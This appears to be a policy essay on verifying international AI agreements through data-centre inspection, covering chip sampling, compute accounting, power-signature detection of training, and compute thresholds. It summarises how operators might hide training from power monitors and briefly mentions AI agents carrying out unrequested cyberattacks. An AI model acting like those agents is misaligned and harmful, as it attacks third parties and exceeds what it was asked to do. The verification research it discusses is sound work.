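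Anthropic, the private company that develops the Claude models, has come closer than any government to repeating the Yankee experiment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. They had started work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power.

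These evaluators can examine how Anthropic trains its models, which is deeper access than inspectors had at Yankee. But the company invited them, and no foreign government takes part. The arrangement therefore offers little to a data-centre owner in Abu Dhabi who has to satisfy American officials. An offer aimed at such owners would have to settle the same points as the Yankee agreement, starting with what the United States would promise.

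### The promise and the object of inspection

Inspectors at a data centre would struggle to check a pledge against military use, like the one for Yankee, because military and civilian work look alike from outside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, considers only rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code. It suggests that governments could limit military models by restricting training data, such as data on weapons. But it adds that small-scale AI may often be enough for a narrow military purpose, and that its methods would not necessarily catch such AI.

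A promise to declare large training runs would be easier to check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes such an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation, and would carry it out only under monitoring. Both could keep developing AI but would find it harder to surprise each other. In a smaller American offer, the operator of a named data centre would declare every large run there. A foreign buyer of American chips could make the same promise about its own site, which would supply the shared pledge that is now missing.

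The offer would also have to specify what inspectors check.

| Object of inspection | What inspectors could establish | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Whether the listed chips are at the site | What the chips are doing, and for whom |
| Computing use | Roughly how much work the chips did, and for which customers | The purpose of the work |
| A named training run | Whether the run used the declared program and data | Whether other runs took place |
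| A model | What the tested copy can do | Whether another copy, perhaps an altered one, is running elsewhere |

Inspecting a training run or a model requires access to things that companies guard closely. A first offer would more sensibly cover chips and computing use, which are enough to check a promise to declare large runs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the formula for the amount of work:

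operations = peak speed of a chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform up to about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed. At 40 per cent of that peak, a site with 100,000 of these chips would perform 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in about 29 days.

### Inspectors, exclusions and terms

The IAEA has the longest experience of inspection, but its Statute concerns nuclear energy. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, opposed global control of AI in July 2026, according to РИА Новости's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Daley imagines a new technical secretariat that the participating governments would run jointly. It would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when the two did not match.

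The inspectors' nationality would matter in an offer meant to reassure foreign buyers. Yankee was a better demonstration because an Argentine inspector could enter unannounced, so an AI inspectorate would need staff from countries that buy American chips. The United States could keep the right it had in 1964 to refuse individual inspectors. Baker and colleagues also separate checking from enforcement, much as the IAEA does. This would make the offer easier to accept, since inspectors could report a discrepancy but not switch off a data centre.

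Military work would be harder to separate from civilian work in a data centre than it was at Brookhaven, where the 1962 agreement listed the buildings that inspectors could enter. The same chip can run a bank's software in the morning and the air force's in the afternoon. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calls computing power much more dual-use than fissile material. The most practical boundary would be around a hall with its own network connections and no military customers. Copying the 1977 exclusion for activities of "direct national security significance" would be risky. Advanced chips have military uses, so an official could apply that phrase to almost any large data centre.

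A data centre's trade secrets are also easier to carry away than Yankee's plutonium was. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, are a computer file, and anyone who copies it has the product. The offer should therefore rule out access to weights, source code and customers' data. The accounting boundary that the 1977 agreement allowed around a secret process would also suit a data centre.

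The Agency paid for its own inspectors at Yankee, but no AI inspectorate has a budget. The United States would probably have to fund the first site, because charging chip buyers would make them pay for a demonstration meant to answer their own complaints. Counting chips takes a few people a few days. The cost would rise if the inspectors also had to install instruments or run their own computing cluster.

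An offer would almost certainly include a right to withdraw, since the United States has kept one in every agreement since 1964. How useful the notice period is depends on how long a run takes. Six months' notice, as at Yankee, would give other governments a long warning before a site could begin an uninspected run. If the United States could remove a site from the list at once, as the 1977 agreement allows in exceptional circumstances, a site with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations within a month of leaving.

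Substitution, which let the United States replace Yankee's plutonium with an equal amount from elsewhere, would work reasonably well for chips. An operator could remove 1,000 chips for repair or resale and replace them with 1,000 of equal performance. But neither set would carry any trace of the work it had done.

### The four safeguards measures in a data centre

Each of the Agency's four measures has a plausible counterpart in a data centre.

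| Measure | At a reactor | At a data centre | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | Plans of the plant | Plans of the halls, power supply and network connections | The site can join others over a network, so its own plans do not show the largest run it could take part in |
| Records | Power output and nuclear material | Serial numbers of chips, logs of jobs, customers' bills | The operator writes the logs, and the chips hold no lasting record to compare with them |
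| Reports | Normally twice a year | Chips added or removed, total computing use, large training runs | A large run can start and finish between two reports |
| Inspections | Counting, measuring and sampling material | Counting chips, reading power meters, repeating parts of declared jobs | Customers use the chips remotely, and copies of a model can leave by cable |

The most important tool that data centre inspectors would lack is the material balance, which inspectors used at West Valley. Inspectors could account for plutonium because it does not disappear, whereas a data centre turns electricity into heat whatever its chips compute. A chip that spent a year on a weapons project looks the same afterwards as one that answered everyday questions.

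Researchers have proposed a substitute called compute accounting, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe as a register of what the chips did. The inspector verifies as many of the entries as possible and then looks at the remainder:

unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours verified as declared work or idle time

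If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, the operator has probably kept the promise. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. The Agency's old table of visits implies an error of 4 per cent, which would leave 2.9 million chip-hours unexplained, as many as 4,000 chips could supply in that time. Nobody has shown that inspectors could get the error that low if the operator was trying to deceive them.

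The balance also covers only activity within the site. A cloud company can move a job to a different data centre before an inspector arrives, whereas a power company could not have moved Yankee's fuel to another reactor overnight. A trained model can also run on chips that no inspector has seen.

### Counting chips by random sample

Inspectors can count chips with methods that already exist. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that a register of chips with physical checks was already technically feasible, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable". Inspectors would not have to find every chip.

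Suppose a site lists 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. An inspector who looks for one chip chosen at random from the list will find it 99 per cent of the time. The chance of finding all of 300 randomly chosen chips is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 per cent, so an inspector who checks 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of discovering that chips are missing.

Smaller gaps need much larger samples.

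| Chips missing from 100,000 | Chance that a check of 300 reveals the gap | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 2,950 |
| 10 | 3% | About 25,900 |

Before the first visit, the two sides would therefore have to agree on how many missing chips matter, much as the Agency settled on 0.2 kilograms of plutonium. One option is the threshold for significant computing power in the American rule of November 2026, which equals about 760 H100s. A check of 300 chips would reveal a gap of that size about 90 per cent of the time. Repeat visits would improve the odds, and if 100 chips stayed missing all year, four checks of 300 would have about a 70 per cent chance of revealing the gap.

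These figures hold only if the inspector chooses the sample after arriving, the operator has no time to bring in chips from elsewhere, and the serial numbers are genuine. The operator could also remove chips the day after a visit, so Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras and controls at the perimeter. A count from the list cannot reveal chips that the operator left off it. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory to address that, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. However, millions of AI chips were already in use by 2024 without any central record.

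Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still not know how the chips were being used. All 100,000 chips could be in their racks while they carried out an undeclared training run, or while a company barred from buying them rented time on them through a subsidiary.

### Methods for checking what the chips do

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check how data centres are used. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think the methods based on people could give some assurance with little preparation, although a small and loyal group might keep a secret. They expect that states could get round the hardware methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

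| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Usable now, with uncertain effect |
| Audits of job logs and bills | Usable with the operator's cooperation |
| Chips that report their own location | At least two years away in late 2024, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Power measurement | Researchers tested it in simulation and on an Nvidia H200 in 2026 |
| Fingerprints of network traffic | Proposed in 2026 |
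| Repeating parts of a declared job | Needs a computing cluster that both sides trust |
| Sealed monitoring hardware beside each chip | One to two years to develop and about a year to produce and fit, according to Scher and Thiergart |

An inspection would naturally start with an audit of logs and bills, because cloud companies already keep them to charge their customers. The auditor would apply the formula for operations to each customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that a customer could avoid a limit by splitting work among several providers, so providers would probably have to share information. The auditor would also rely on records that the operator controls, the same weakness the Atomic Energy Commission's staff saw in reactor records.

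Inspectors could measure a site's power use without relying on the operator's word. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat the same cycle of calculation and exchange, and the site's power use rises and falls with it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a program that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs at a site that had declared only inference, the work of running finished models for users. It raised false alarms 1 per cent of the time and needed only two power readings a second.

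The study then tested eight ways of hiding the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle succeeded. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the program still detected at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, training hidden this way needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

These are the most encouraging results so far for an inspector who distrusts the operator, but they come from simulated power data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from real hardware, but from one Nvidia H200 rather than a building with 100,000 chips. An inspector also cannot tell from a power meter what a model is for. If the site has declared a training run, the inspector has to find out whether it is concealing a second one, which is harder than detecting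 training at a site that should have none.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The inspector's equipment would turn all the traffic into timestamped hashes, which are short codes that change if the data changes but do not reveal the data. The inspector could later ask the operator to show that the declared work matched the hashes. This resembles the 1977 accounting boundary, because the inspector has evidence about what crossed the boundary without seeing the process inside. Someone would still have to check that the declared work was within the rules.

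That check could involve repeating part of a training run to see whether it gives the recorded result. The operator would have to hand over code and data, so the test would need a computing cluster that neither side could use to steal them or fake the answer, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, sets out the most ambitious proposal. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design that includes a separate processor and a secure enclosure. The processor could save snapshots of a chip's memory for comparison with the declared work, or control which other chips that chip may communicate with. In one version, tampering with the enclosure destroys the chip. Both governments would have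 to trust that nobody had built a secret way into the device, and American companies would have to allow it next to their most valuable hardware.

A site that promised not to train large models could accept simpler inspections. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that the groups would have to exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would only have to check the wiring, without seeing any code.

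### Computing thresholds after December 2026

A promise to declare large training runs needs a definition of "large". Developers and governments have often set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a statement that many used "considerably less" and says that the figure covers all stages of training.

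An inspected site could therefore have trained several leading models in 2026 without making any declaration at the 10²⁶ level. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving the company Hugging Face outside regulation. In that incident, OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026.

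The lower threshold would make inspection much more demanding. The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach each level, again at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Chips | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 months | 8 years |
| 4,000 | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

At a threshold of 10²⁶, the 1,000 missing chips in the sampling example would hardly matter, because they would be out of date before they finished a run. At 10²⁵, they could finish one in less than a year. The same is true of the 4 per cent accounting error, which equals the output of 4,000 chips. If visits had to keep pace with accumulating error, as under the Agency's rules, a 100,000-chip site would need one visit every two years at the higher threshold and five a year at the lower one.

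One contributor to the LessWrong thread went further and suggested that Anthropic's statement is bad news for any agreement based on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough for dangerous models. Another replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the outcome depends on how much computing dangerous abilities require. Both points are reasonable. The statement shows that a fixed threshold loses value as training methods improve, but not that 10²⁵ operations are enough for every dangerous ability.

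Developers have begun to discuss limits based on the models themselves. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. This would track improvements that a computing threshold misses. However, Kaplan sees drawbacks, and the measure leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Foreign inspectors would also need a way to test the model, whereas they could check a computing threshold by counting chips and reading meters.

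### Three scales of offer

The United States could offer one named site, as it did with Yankee. It could instead publish a list for the inspector to choose from, as it has since 1980, or accept the same rules as every other country. The table compares how far each option would address the complaints of the 1960s and the present complaint about access to chips.

| Complaint | One named site | A list for the inspector to choose from | Identical rules for all |
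|---|---|---|---|
| Only countries that import chips face checks | Slightly | Largely, for commercial sites | Fully |
| Inspection infringes sovereignty | Partly, by example | Partly, by example | Partly, since every country gives up the same amount |
| Inspection slows less advanced countries | No | No | Only with help towards the cost |
| Military computing stays outside | No | No | Only if the rules include military sites |
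| Inspectors expose secrets and raise costs | Partly, for one company | Largely, if competitors come under inspection | Fully as to fairness, though the costs remain |
| Washington refuses or restricts chip sales | No | No | Only if inspection replaces some restrictions |

Offering a single site would be cheapest and could start soonest. From the inspections, the operator of a data centre abroad could learn how long it takes to count the chips, how often the count interrupts work and whether any information leaks. But a site with 100,000 chips would hold at most 5 per cent of the millions in use, and its owner could send sensitive jobs elsewhere. One named site is therefore weaker evidence about a country's AI than one reactor was about its civil nuclear industry.

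A list would spread the burden among competing American companies, the issue that mattered most to Japan and West Germany in 1967. An inspector could concentrate on the large cloud companies that compete with foreign ones, following Australia's approach to fuel factories. Companies could still move work away from a selected site, so the inspector would need meters or other permanent equipment there as well as visits. The United States would also decide what went on the list.

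Obligations would be equal only if the rules were identical. The United States would then have to give up its right to withdraw sites whenever it liked and accept the same treatment of military computing as every other country. No nuclear-weapon state has agreed to such terms for its reactors, and President Trump's speech at the UN makes them an unlikely starting point for AI.

Baker and colleagues argue that checks on how customers use exported chips might replace some bans on whole countries, which would let American companies sell more. Buyers would then get access to chips in return for admitting inspectors, as recipients of reactor fuel did in the 1960s when they accepted inspection in return for fuel. To make this change, the American government would have to trust the checks more than it trusts a ban, and few of the methods are ready to be relied on in that way.

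### The case against an offer

Opponents could first object that inspectors might spy. Daley argues that access which reassures an inspector may also expose something of strategic value, and he gives the nuclear test ban talks of 1963 as an example. Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, partly because inspections could provide both assurance and a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors. Visitors to a data centre could learn how its owner connects and cools the chips, and its power use might reveal when a new model was in training.

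An offer limited to counting chips would reveal little sensitive information, and with meters at the edge of the site, inspectors would not need access to weights or code. Checks on how the chips are used would carry a greater risk of exposing secrets. Daley warns that better AI analysis will help inspectors detect violations but also help them infer things they were not supposed to learn. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish said that Anthropic had disclosed its figures because the issue mattered more than the competitive disadvantage, which suggests that at least one company would accept some exposure.

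The physical risk is harder to dismiss. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Satellites can already locate a large site, but an inspector could see which equipment would be hardest to replace. Monitoring devices could also contain backdoors into the network. The United States could reduce these risks by choosing an older commercial site, refusing particular inspectors and testing every device first, but these precautions would make the visit less like the inspections it asked other countries to accept. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the most rigorous form of auditing, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible" anywhere.

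Rivals might also give nothing in return. The Soviet Union did not open a reactor when the United States opened Yankee, and China might respond the same way. Daley adds that a country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead in AI has no incentive to join even a mutual warning system. Someone who believes the United States has such a lead could reasonably oppose a one-sided offer. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

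A small offer could be useful even if it did not persuade China. The inspections at Yankee were useful before anyone copied them because they gave inspectors practice. AI inspectors have had almost no practice, and Baker and colleagues include pilot programmes among the steps that would turn their proposals into tested methods. Counting the chips at one commercial site and metering its power from outside could show within a year how well these methods work and how much they disrupt the business.

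The United States could run that trial with only American inspectors, which would put fewer secrets at risk. It would learn whether the equipment worked, but foreign governments would have to trust its account of the results. A trial meant to persuade those governments would have to include some of their own inspectors.
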